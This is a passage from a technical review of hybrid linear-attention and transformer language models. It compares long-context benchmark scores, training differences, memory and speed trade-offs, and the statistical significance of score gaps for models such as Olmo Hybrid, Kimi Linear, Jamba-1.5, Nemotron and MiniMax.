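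The hybrid's small lead comes almost entirely from variable tracking, which accounts for 27 of the roughly 27.6 points that the lead adds up to over 13 tasks. Its gains on the other tasks roughly cancel its loss on frequent-word extraction, where it scored 23.3 and the transformer 51.7. The published task scores are consistent with only 40 examples per task, which would put the standard error of each average at up to 2.2 points. Hybrid-KSA's 5.8-point lead is more reliable, although variable tracking accounts for about 40% of it.

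The training data for all these models included sequences that resembled long-context benchmarks, so their RULER scores partly measure how well each design learned the format of such tests.

### Olmo Hybrid and Olmo 3

The research institute Ai2 has published the largest recent pair of models. In *Olmo Hybrid*, Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter hybrid on up to 6 trillion tokens and compared it with Ai2's earlier Olmo 3 7B. The hybrid has three Gated DeltaNet layers for each attention layer. It matched Olmo 3's MMLU score with 49% fewer training tokens.

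To extend the models to long inputs, the team used YaRN on both. It also tried DroPE on the hybrid, which removes RoPE from the attention layers altogether. These are the RULER scores:

| Model and extension method | 4K | 8K | 16K | 32K | 64K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3, YaRN | 95.8 | 89.3 | 83.2 | 78.9 | 70.9 |
| Olmo Hybrid, YaRN | 92.8 | 91.3 | 90.0 | 84.7 | 76.9 |
| Olmo Hybrid, DroPE | 92.2 | 89.8 | 88.4 | 86.2 | 85.0 |

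The hybrid leads Olmo 3 by 14.1 points at 64K, but by 6.0 when both models use the same extension method. The other 8.1 points come from DroPE. Merrill and colleagues suspect that DroPE suits hybrids because the recurrent layers already keep track of word order. If so, the gain from DroPE would be a real advantage of the architecture, but the comparison doesn't include a version of Olmo 3 with DroPE.

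Three-quarters of Olmo 3's layers use sliding windows of 4,096 tokens, so it is not a full-attention transformer either. Olmo Hybrid replaces exactly those layers with Gated DeltaNet layers, and both models use ordinary attention in the remaining quarter. The 6-point lead is therefore evidence that Gated DeltaNet layers work better alongside attention than large sliding windows do. Gated DeltaNet layers also need much less memory, storing about 0.55 million numbers per layer against 8.39 million for the sliding windows. Large windows may have slowed Olmo 3's learning of retrieval, as they did in Qiao and colleagues' small models, but the differences in those models shrank with training, and Olmo 3 had a lot of training.

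The two models are closely but not perfectly matched. Merrill and colleagues changed the number and size of the heads, doubled the batch size in the later training and filtered the data for that stage slightly differently.

Qiao and colleagues also removed RoPE from the attention layers of a hybrid with 128-token windows and 0.66 billion parameters. The model's RULER average at 16K rose from 46.1 to 52.9, mainly because it retrieved several values at once much more reliably, but its score on frequent-word extraction fell from 35.0 to 0.5. NVIDIA's hybrid also has no position encoding, which may partly explain why it was unexpectedly weak on the same task.

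### Converting a trained transformer

Training every design from scratch is expensive, so many teams start from a finished transformer and replace some of its attention layers. Lan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Morphing into Hybrid Attention Models*, describe a typical procedure:

1. Give each attention layer a linear-attention counterpart and train it to reproduce the original layer's output.
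2. Choose which layers keep ordinary attention.
3. Train the resulting hybrid to match the original model's predictions.
4. Fine-tune it on longer texts.

The second step is hard because keeping attention in 9 of the 36 layers of Qwen3-4B, for example, allows about 94 million combinations. Lan and colleagues sample combinations, run each as a complete hybrid, and adjust the model's weights and the preference for each layer together. On Qwen3 models of 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, the layers they chose raised the RULER average by 2.42 points and the LongBench average by 1.08 over those chosen by an earlier method. The number of attention layers and the later training were the same, so the gain comes from placement alone. Two hybrids with the same ratio of layers can therefore differ by a few points on RULER for reasons unrelated to their recurrent layers.

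A successful conversion shows that a model can keep most of a transformer's abilities with few attention layers, but not that the hybrid could have learned them by itself, because the weights and the training targets both come from a transformer. A failed conversion is even harder to interpret, since the new layers may have had too little training to replace the old ones.

In the OneRec team's experiments, the linear hybrid trained from scratch beat full attention by 3.8 points at 4K, while the converted one lost by 6.5. On MMLU, the converted model scored 7.5 points below full attention, and the one trained from scratch scored slightly above it. The two experiments seem to have used different linear layers, which could explain some of the reversal, but conversion also favours designs that resemble the original model.

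The share of layers with attention also appears to have a different effect after conversion. In a separate test of converted models, Hybrid-KSA averaged 78.7 on RULER with attention in half of its layers, 83.0 with a quarter and 83.8 with a sixth. Attention in more layers should not reduce what a model can look up, so these differences probably reflect how well each conversion went.

### RULER gains without better answers

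Qiao and colleagues published scores for every task in RULER and LongBench, so readers can check whether QASPER scores rise and fall with RULER scores when the training data are the same. The table covers a full-attention transformer and the hybrid with 128-token windows, with and without RoPE in its attention layers. All the models trained on about 100 billion tokens, and the RULER inputs are 16K tokens long. The last column gives the average score on LongBench's eight document question-answering datasets, including QASPER.

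| Model | RULER | QASPER | Eight question datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.22B, full attention | 25.1 | 14.1 | 10.4 |
| 0.22B, hybrid | 35.3 | 16.5 | 10.9 |
| 0.22B, hybrid without RoPE | 44.8 | 14.4 | 10.6 |
| 0.66B, full attention | 47.2 | 18.7 | 12.8 |
| 0.66B, hybrid | 46.1 | 17.1 | 12.3 |
| 0.66B, hybrid without RoPE | 52.9 | 19.1 | 13.7 |

At the smaller size, the best hybrid scores 20 points higher than the transformer on RULER and 0.3 points higher on QASPER. Its overall LongBench average is 1.3 points higher, but nearly all of that difference comes from four summarisation datasets. Tripling the size of the transformer raised its QASPER score by 4.6 points, far more than any change of architecture.

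These models may be too weak for better retrieval to improve their answers. The smaller ones scored only a little higher on QASPER than GPT-3.5 did without the papers. The three models with 0.66 billion parameters rank in the same order in every column, but their QASPER scores differ by at most 2 points on 200 questions, so the agreement could be due to chance.

Training can also raise a model's average RULER score without improving its question answering. In *Multi-State Linear Attention with Generalized Second-Order Routing*, Hwang, Chun and colleagues (2026) started with a 1.3-billion-parameter Gated DeltaNet model trained on 50 billion tokens. They trained it on another 2 billion tokens at a length of 16K, with needle tasks added to a tenth of the samples, and then briefly on a mixture that was half RULER-style questions. Its average on eight RULER tasks at 16K rose from 13.0 to 49.6.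 Its score for finding a number in essays rose from 25.2 to 99.2, while its score on SQuAD questions stayed at 8.3.

Extra memory helped more with the questions. Hwang and colleagues gave the same training to a version that stores a separate state for every 256 tokens and learns how to weight them. It averaged 62.7 and scored 13.7 on SQuAD, but its memory use grows with the length of the input.

### Do results at one billion parameters hold at larger sizes?

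Hybrids seem to have lower prediction error across model sizes. Bae and colleagues found this at 350 million and 1 billion parameters, and Merrill and colleagues found it at 7 billion.

Retrieval scores are less stable across model sizes. In Qiao and colleagues' experiment, the hybrid that kept RoPE scored 10 points higher than the transformer on RULER at 0.22 billion parameters but 1 point lower at 0.66 billion. On the multi-key 1 task, the transformer's score rose from 30.0 to 95.5 between the two sizes, while the hybrid's rose from 75.5 to 83.5. The smaller transformer had apparently not yet learned to ignore the task's three distractors.

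The number of attention layers a hybrid needs may also depend on its size. Qiao and colleagues compared sliding-window hybrids that had attention in half of their layers with ones that had it in a quarter. Among the smallest models, those with attention in a quarter of their layers were worse at using distant text, but the gap closed as the models grew. A ratio that works well in a large model may give a small model with few layers too few attention layers. NVIDIA's 8-billion-parameter hybrid retrieved well with only four attention layers.

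Later comparisons add little evidence about larger pure recurrent models. The pure recurrent models that Wang, Bae and Hwang and their colleagues tested on recall have at most 1.3 billion parameters, and Merrill and colleagues' main comparison at 7 billion is between a hybrid and another mixed design. NVIDIA's Mamba-2 model from 2024 is still the largest pure recurrent model in any of these same-data comparisons, and it predates the use of the delta rule in models of that size.

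## What can the scores of released models show about architecture?

The scores of released models can show that a hybrid works well on very long inputs, but they rarely show how much of its success comes from the architecture. Most companies compare their own model with other companies' models, which differ in training data, size and much else. Moonshot AI and MiniMax have also compared hybrids with closely matched transformers and drew opposite conclusions.

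### Jamba-1.5 and Gemini

AI21's Jamba-1.5 models are hybrids with one attention layer for every seven Mamba layers. They are also mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. The large version uses 94 billion of its 398 billion parameters per token.

AI21 reports an effective length of 256K tokens for both Jamba-1.5 models. At that length, Jamba-1.5-Large scored 93.9 and Jamba-1.5-Mini scored 86.1, which is only half a point above RULER's threshold.

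AI21 also states that no other model had a confirmed effective length of 256K. The obvious rival was Gemini 1.5 Pro, but AI21 could not reproduce its published scores and measured only 65.1 at 256K. *Jamba-1.5* suggests that Google's updates since the preview version had made Gemini worse at RULER. Many of the failures were refusals or missing answers, so the 65.1 is weak evidence about Gemini's memory. The discrepancy also shows that a published score may not hold for a later version of a model with the same name.

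The table compares Jamba with transformers from Meta. The last two rows are questions about novels, with inputs that average 100K tokens.

| Test | Jamba-1.5-Large | Llama 3.1 70B | Jamba-1.5-Mini | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RULER at 128K | 95.1 | 66.6 | 89.8 | 77.0 |
| Novels, multiple choice | 80.4 | 78.2 | 76.9 | 65.1 |
| Novels, written answers | 34.9 | 36.7 | 40.6 | 27.1 |

Jamba-1.5-Large leads Llama by 28.5 points on RULER but by only 2.2 on the multiple-choice questions, and it trails on the written answers. The smaller Jamba beats the larger one on written answers, so the written-answer score probably depends on more than how well a model uses a long text.

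Training may explain part of Jamba's lead on RULER. AI21 fine-tuned Jamba on synthetic questions about documents and placed some of those documents among similar texts, much as RULER does. It did not train a transformer in the same way. Its only matched comparison was between small models trained on 100 billion tokens. In that comparison, Mamba-2 did better than the original Mamba without attention layers but worse in a hybrid with them. AI21 suspects that Mamba-2's larger state matters less when attention layers can look up anything in the text.

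### Nemotron and the Qwen hybrids

NVIDIA's argument for hybrids is mainly about speed. *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025) points out that a model with few attention layers has less cache to read for each token it generates. In *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), the company reports that its 30-billion-parameter hybrid beat OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B and Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B on RULER at several context lengths. The three companies used their own data and training methods, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of architecture.

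A more recent NVIDIA model shows how much training can affect a score when the architecture stays the same. According to *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), NVIDIA first extended Nemotron 3.5 Super to inputs of a million tokens, then trained it on 65.4 billion tokens of software-engineering data at a length of 256K. After the second stage, its RULER score at a million tokens was 33.5. Another 9 billion tokens of long-context training, less than 0.04% of the 25 trillion used to pretrain the model's predecessor, raised the score to 81.0. If NVIDIA had released the model before this additional training, the same architecture would have looked poor at this length.

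The table gives other examples of large changes within one architecture. Jet-Nemotron is a hybrid of linear and ordinary attention. Tang and colleagues developed Jet-Long, a method for compressing the positions of distant tokens, and applied it to Jet-Nemotron.

| What changed | Model | RULER before | RULER after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last stage of long-context training | Nemotron 3.5 Super, 1M tokens | 33.5 | 81.0 |
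| Instruction and reasoning training | Nemotron 3 Ultra, 1M tokens | 76.8 | 94.7 |
| Encoding of positions, without retraining | Jet-Nemotron 2B, 128K tokens | 8.5 | 33.8 |
| Size, from 12 to 94 billion active parameters | Jamba-1.5, 256K tokens | 86.1 | 93.9 |

(NVIDIA may have run its two Ultra tests differently, and the two Jamba models may differ in more than size.)

Whether a model reasons before it answers matters too, as it did for the reasoning models that ran out of output tokens on Oolong.

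Comparing models from a single company removes only some of these differences. Alibaba has released both transformers and hybrids under the name Qwen. In Rossi's tests on LongBench v2, the hybrid Qwen3.6 scored far higher than the transformer Qwen2.5-14B, but it is also much newer and had a more helpful prompt.

### Kimi Linear and its matched baselines

Moonshot's evidence is stronger because the company trained its own baselines. *Kimi Linear* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compares a full-attention transformer with a hybrid that has three Kimi Delta Attention layers for each full-attention layer. It also includes a Gated DeltaNet hybrid and a version of the first hybrid with RoPE in its full-attention layers, which otherwise have no position encoding. All four models have 48 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active, and were trained on 1.4 trillion tokens with the same recipe.

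These are some of the scores that *Kimi Linear* reports at 128K tokens. In MRCR, a model must find one of several similar passages in a long conversation. Frames questions require combining information from several Wikipedia articles.

| Test | Full attention | Gated DeltaNet hybrid | Kimi Linear with RoPE | Kimi Linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RULER | 81.3 | 80.5 | 78.8 | 84.3 |
| MRCR | 22.6 | 23.9 | 22.0 | 29.6 |
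| LongBench v2 | 36.1 | 32.6 | 35.4 | 35.0 |
| Frames | 60.5 | 58.7 | 59.9 | 58.8 |
| Average of all eight tests | 52.2 | 51.2 | 51.8 | 54.5 |

Kimi Linear has the best average, but the transformer scored higher on three of the eight long-context tests, including LongBench v2 and Frames, so the paper's abstract overstates the result when it claims a lead over full attention on every task. The transformer's leads on LongBench v2 and Frames are small enough to be due to chance. Still, as in several of the smaller same-data comparisons, Kimi Linear's advantage on RULER did not carry over to questions about real documents.

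The RULER lead also depends on leaving out RoPE. With RoPE, the hybrid scored 2.5 points below the transformer, and without it, the hybrid scored 3 points above. Zhang and colleagues suggest that RoPE makes the attention layers concentrate too much on nearby text. As with Olmo Hybrid, the gain from removing RoPE may be a real advantage of the design, but the comparison includes no transformer without RoPE.

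A badly tuned baseline is a less likely explanation here than in some other studies. In separate, smaller experiments, Zhang and colleagues searched for the best training settings for the transformers and used those settings for the hybrids. The hybrids still predicted text better than the transformers for the same amount of computation.

Moonshot trained the Kimi Linear model it released publicly on 5.7 trillion tokens, four times as many as it used for the matched models, so this comparison excludes its scores. Moonshot has since used the same recurrent layers in a much larger model, Kimi K3, which the company's product site describes as the first open model with 2.8 trillion parameters (Kimi, 2026). Using the layers at that scale is good evidence that Moonshot trusts the design, but not that a transformer of the same size would have performed worse.

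### Why MiniMax went back to full attention

MiniMax-Text-01, a hybrid of Lightning Attention and ordinary attention, did well on RULER. For its next series, M2, MiniMax returned to full attention in every layer. The company's head of pretraining explained the decision in a post that *Trouble in LA LA Land* (Scholak, 2025) dates to October 25, 2025. Moonshot published *Kimi Linear* five days later.

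*Why Did M2 End Up as a Full Attention Model?*, a post by Sun, gives two main reasons for MiniMax's choice, one of which is that benchmarks had failed to reveal a weakness in its hybrid model. The hybrid looked as good as full attention on MMLU, LongBench and other standard tests, but at a larger scale it was clearly worse at complex reasoning that connects several facts. MiniMax built new tests for this weakness and improved the hybrid until it seemed to match full attention on them. However, the team could not tell whether those tests would still predict real performance in a larger model, or whether the hybrid had other hidden weaknesses.

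The other reason is that the software for linear attention was immature. In theory, linear attention becomes cheaper than full attention at a few thousand tokens. In practice, MiniMax still had to solve several problems:

- A recurrent state is more sensitive to rounding than a key-value cache, so it is harder to store in a compact number format.
- Many requests begin with text that the system has already processed, and the software has to be able to reuse that work.
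- Services speed up generation by drafting several tokens cheaply and then checking them together, which is harder to combine with a recurrent state.

Sun expected all three problems to be solvable. These problems are good reasons for a company not to use linear attention yet, but they aren't evidence that it retains less information.

MiniMax describes the Lightning Attention hybrid's weakness but gives no scores for it. The scores in *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) are for a different hybrid, which combines full attention with sliding-window attention. In the last two rows, the model has to translate Kalamang, a language with very few speakers, using reference material in the prompt.

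| Test | Full attention | Sliding-window hybrid |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 85.5 | 85.6 |
| RULER common-word extraction, 32K | 99.0 | 99.0 |
| RULER common-word extraction, 128K | 90.0 | 72.0 |
| RULER multi-query, 128K | 99.0 | 93.0 |
| Kalamang to English | 60.0 | 45.0 |
| English to Kalamang | 44.8 | 27.2 |

The hybrid matched full attention on MMLU and at 32K but did much worse at 128K and on translation. This is good evidence against MiniMax's conversion, which continued training a model that had started with full attention. Sun suspects that the attention heads responsible for retrieval had formed too early for later training to replace them. A hybrid trained from scratch, like Kimi Linear, would not have this problem. The two companies' results are compatible because they tested different layers and trained them differently.

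MiniMax changed course again in 2026. VentureBeat reported that its next model, M3, would use a new form of sparse attention. *MiniMax Goes Sparse* (2026) describes a diagram that a MiniMax manager posted on May 26. At a million tokens, the diagram shows speed-ups of 9.7 times for reading the input and 15.6 times for generating text. Sparse attention normally keeps the whole cache and reads only part of it, so the change is not a return to fixed-size memory.

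### What "equal" can mean

Models with similar numbers of active parameters can differ greatly in total parameters. Jamba-1.5-Large has 1.3 times as many active parameters as Llama 3.1 70B, but 5.7 times as many in total.

Equal size does not mean equal training either. A common estimate of training compute is

$$C\approx 6ND$$

where $N$ is the number of active parameters and $D$ the number of training tokens. Nemotron 3 Nano and Moonshot's matched models both have about 3 billion active parameters. But Nemotron trained on 25 trillion tokens and Moonshot's models on 1.4 trillion, so Nemotron used about 19 times as much compute. If it scored higher than one of Moonshot's models, this difference would be an obvious explanation.

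A comparison of the two models at equal memory depends on how many people use them at once. At 16 bits per parameter, Llama 3.1 70B takes 140 GB and Jamba-1.5-Large takes 796 GB. AI21's figures imply that each input of 128K tokens then adds about 40 GB of cache for Llama and 4.5 GB for Jamba.

| Inputs processed at once | Llama 3.1 70B | Jamba-1.5-Large |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 180 GB | 801 GB |
| 10 | 540 GB | 841 GB |
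| 20 | 940 GB | 886 GB |
| 40 | 1,740 GB | 976 GB |

Llama, the transformer, needs less memory for up to 18 inputs, and Jamba, the hybrid, needs less from 19 onward. Storing both models' parameters in 8 bits would move the crossover to 10 inputs. On these figures, Llama is the better choice for a single user on a machine with limited memory, and Jamba is better for a company with many users and long documents.

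Speed depends on input length in a similar way. Zhang and colleagues found that Kimi Linear and the matched transformer took about the same time to read inputs of 4K to 16K tokens, but that Kimi Linear was 2.3 times as fast at 512K and 2.9 times as fast at a million. A hybrid's speed might therefore justify accepting a lower score on a million-token input, but not on an average QASPER paper.

Published speeds also reflect software and number formats. NVIDIA reports that Nemotron 3 Ultra has 5.9 times the throughput (text processed or generated per second) of GLM-5.1 and 1.6 times that of Qwen3.5, which is also a hybrid. But *Nemotron 3 Ultra* notes that NVIDIA ran its own model on one serving program and the others on another. For Nemotron 3.5 Super, switching from 16-bit numbers to a 4-bit format multiplied throughput by 2.43. That is more than the model's lead over the Qwen models in the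 same report, where it had 2.34 times the throughput of one version of Qwen3.5 and 1.90 times that of the newer Qwen3.8 Flash-Next.

### How large a gap has to be

A RULER average is an estimate from a limited number of questions. If a model's true accuracy on task $i$ is $p_i$ and each task has $n$ examples that are simply right or wrong, the standard error of the average over 13 tasks is

$$\mathrm{SE}=\frac{1}{13}\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{13}\frac{p_i(1-p_i)}{n}}$$

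If a model's accuracy is 90% on every task, with 20 examples per task, the standard error of its average score is $\sqrt{0.09/260}$, or about 1.9 points. The standard error of the gap between two such models, tested on different questions, is about 1.4 times as large. The last column shows how large the gap must be to be statistically significant at the usual 95% level.

| Examples per task | Standard error of one average | Gap needed between two models |
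|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.9 | 5.2 |
| 100 | 0.8 | 2.3 |
| 500 | 0.4 | 1.0 |

The standard errors are smaller if some tasks are much easier than others. A model that scores 100% on 11 tasks and 35% on the other two also averages 90, but its standard error with 20 examples per task is only 1.2. Testing both models on the same questions usually reduces the standard error of the difference between their scores too.

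At 128K tokens, the base version of Nemotron 3 Ultra scored 92.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp scored 91.9. This 0.6-point gap would be too small to show which model is better, even with 500 examples per task. With 100 per task, the number NVIDIA used for the base model in *Nemotron 3 Super*, the gap would have to be about 2 points to show which is better. Kimi Linear's 3-point lead over full attention would be clear with 500 examples per task and barely clear with 100, but with 20 it could easily be due to chance.

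In one experiment, Tang and colleagues generated three separate sets of RULER questions, with 100 examples per task in each, and published the mean score and half the difference between the highest and lowest scores. The half-difference shows how much the scores vary with the choice of questions, but not how much they would vary if someone trained the model again. Companies rarely train a large model twice, so the variation from training is usually unknown.

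### What to report besides the average

An average can hide a serious weakness in one or two tasks. MiniMax's sliding-window hybrid lost 18 points on common-word extraction and 6 on multi-query at 128K. If its scores on the other 11 RULER tasks had stayed the same, the average would have fallen by only

$$\frac{18+6}{13}\approx 1.8$$

points. A test with 20 examples per task would probably have missed the drop in the average, but per-task scores would still have given some warning about common-word extraction.

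For tests on real documents, developers should also report how the model scores without the document, as Bai and colleagues suggest. Suppose one model scores 45 on QASPER with the paper and 20 without it, while another scores 42 and 12. The first model has the higher score with the paper, but it gains only 25 points from having it, while the second gains 30. This check matters most for released models, because their training data differ.

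Testing several prompts shows whether a ranking depends on the wording. In NVIDIA's 8-billion-parameter comparison, small changes to the prompt moved the hybrid model's MuSiQue score by more than 5 points. Developers who tune the prompt for their own model but use a standard one for the others can create a lead of that size between equally capable models. If they published every model's range of scores on the same set of prompts, readers could see whether the lead holds across prompts.
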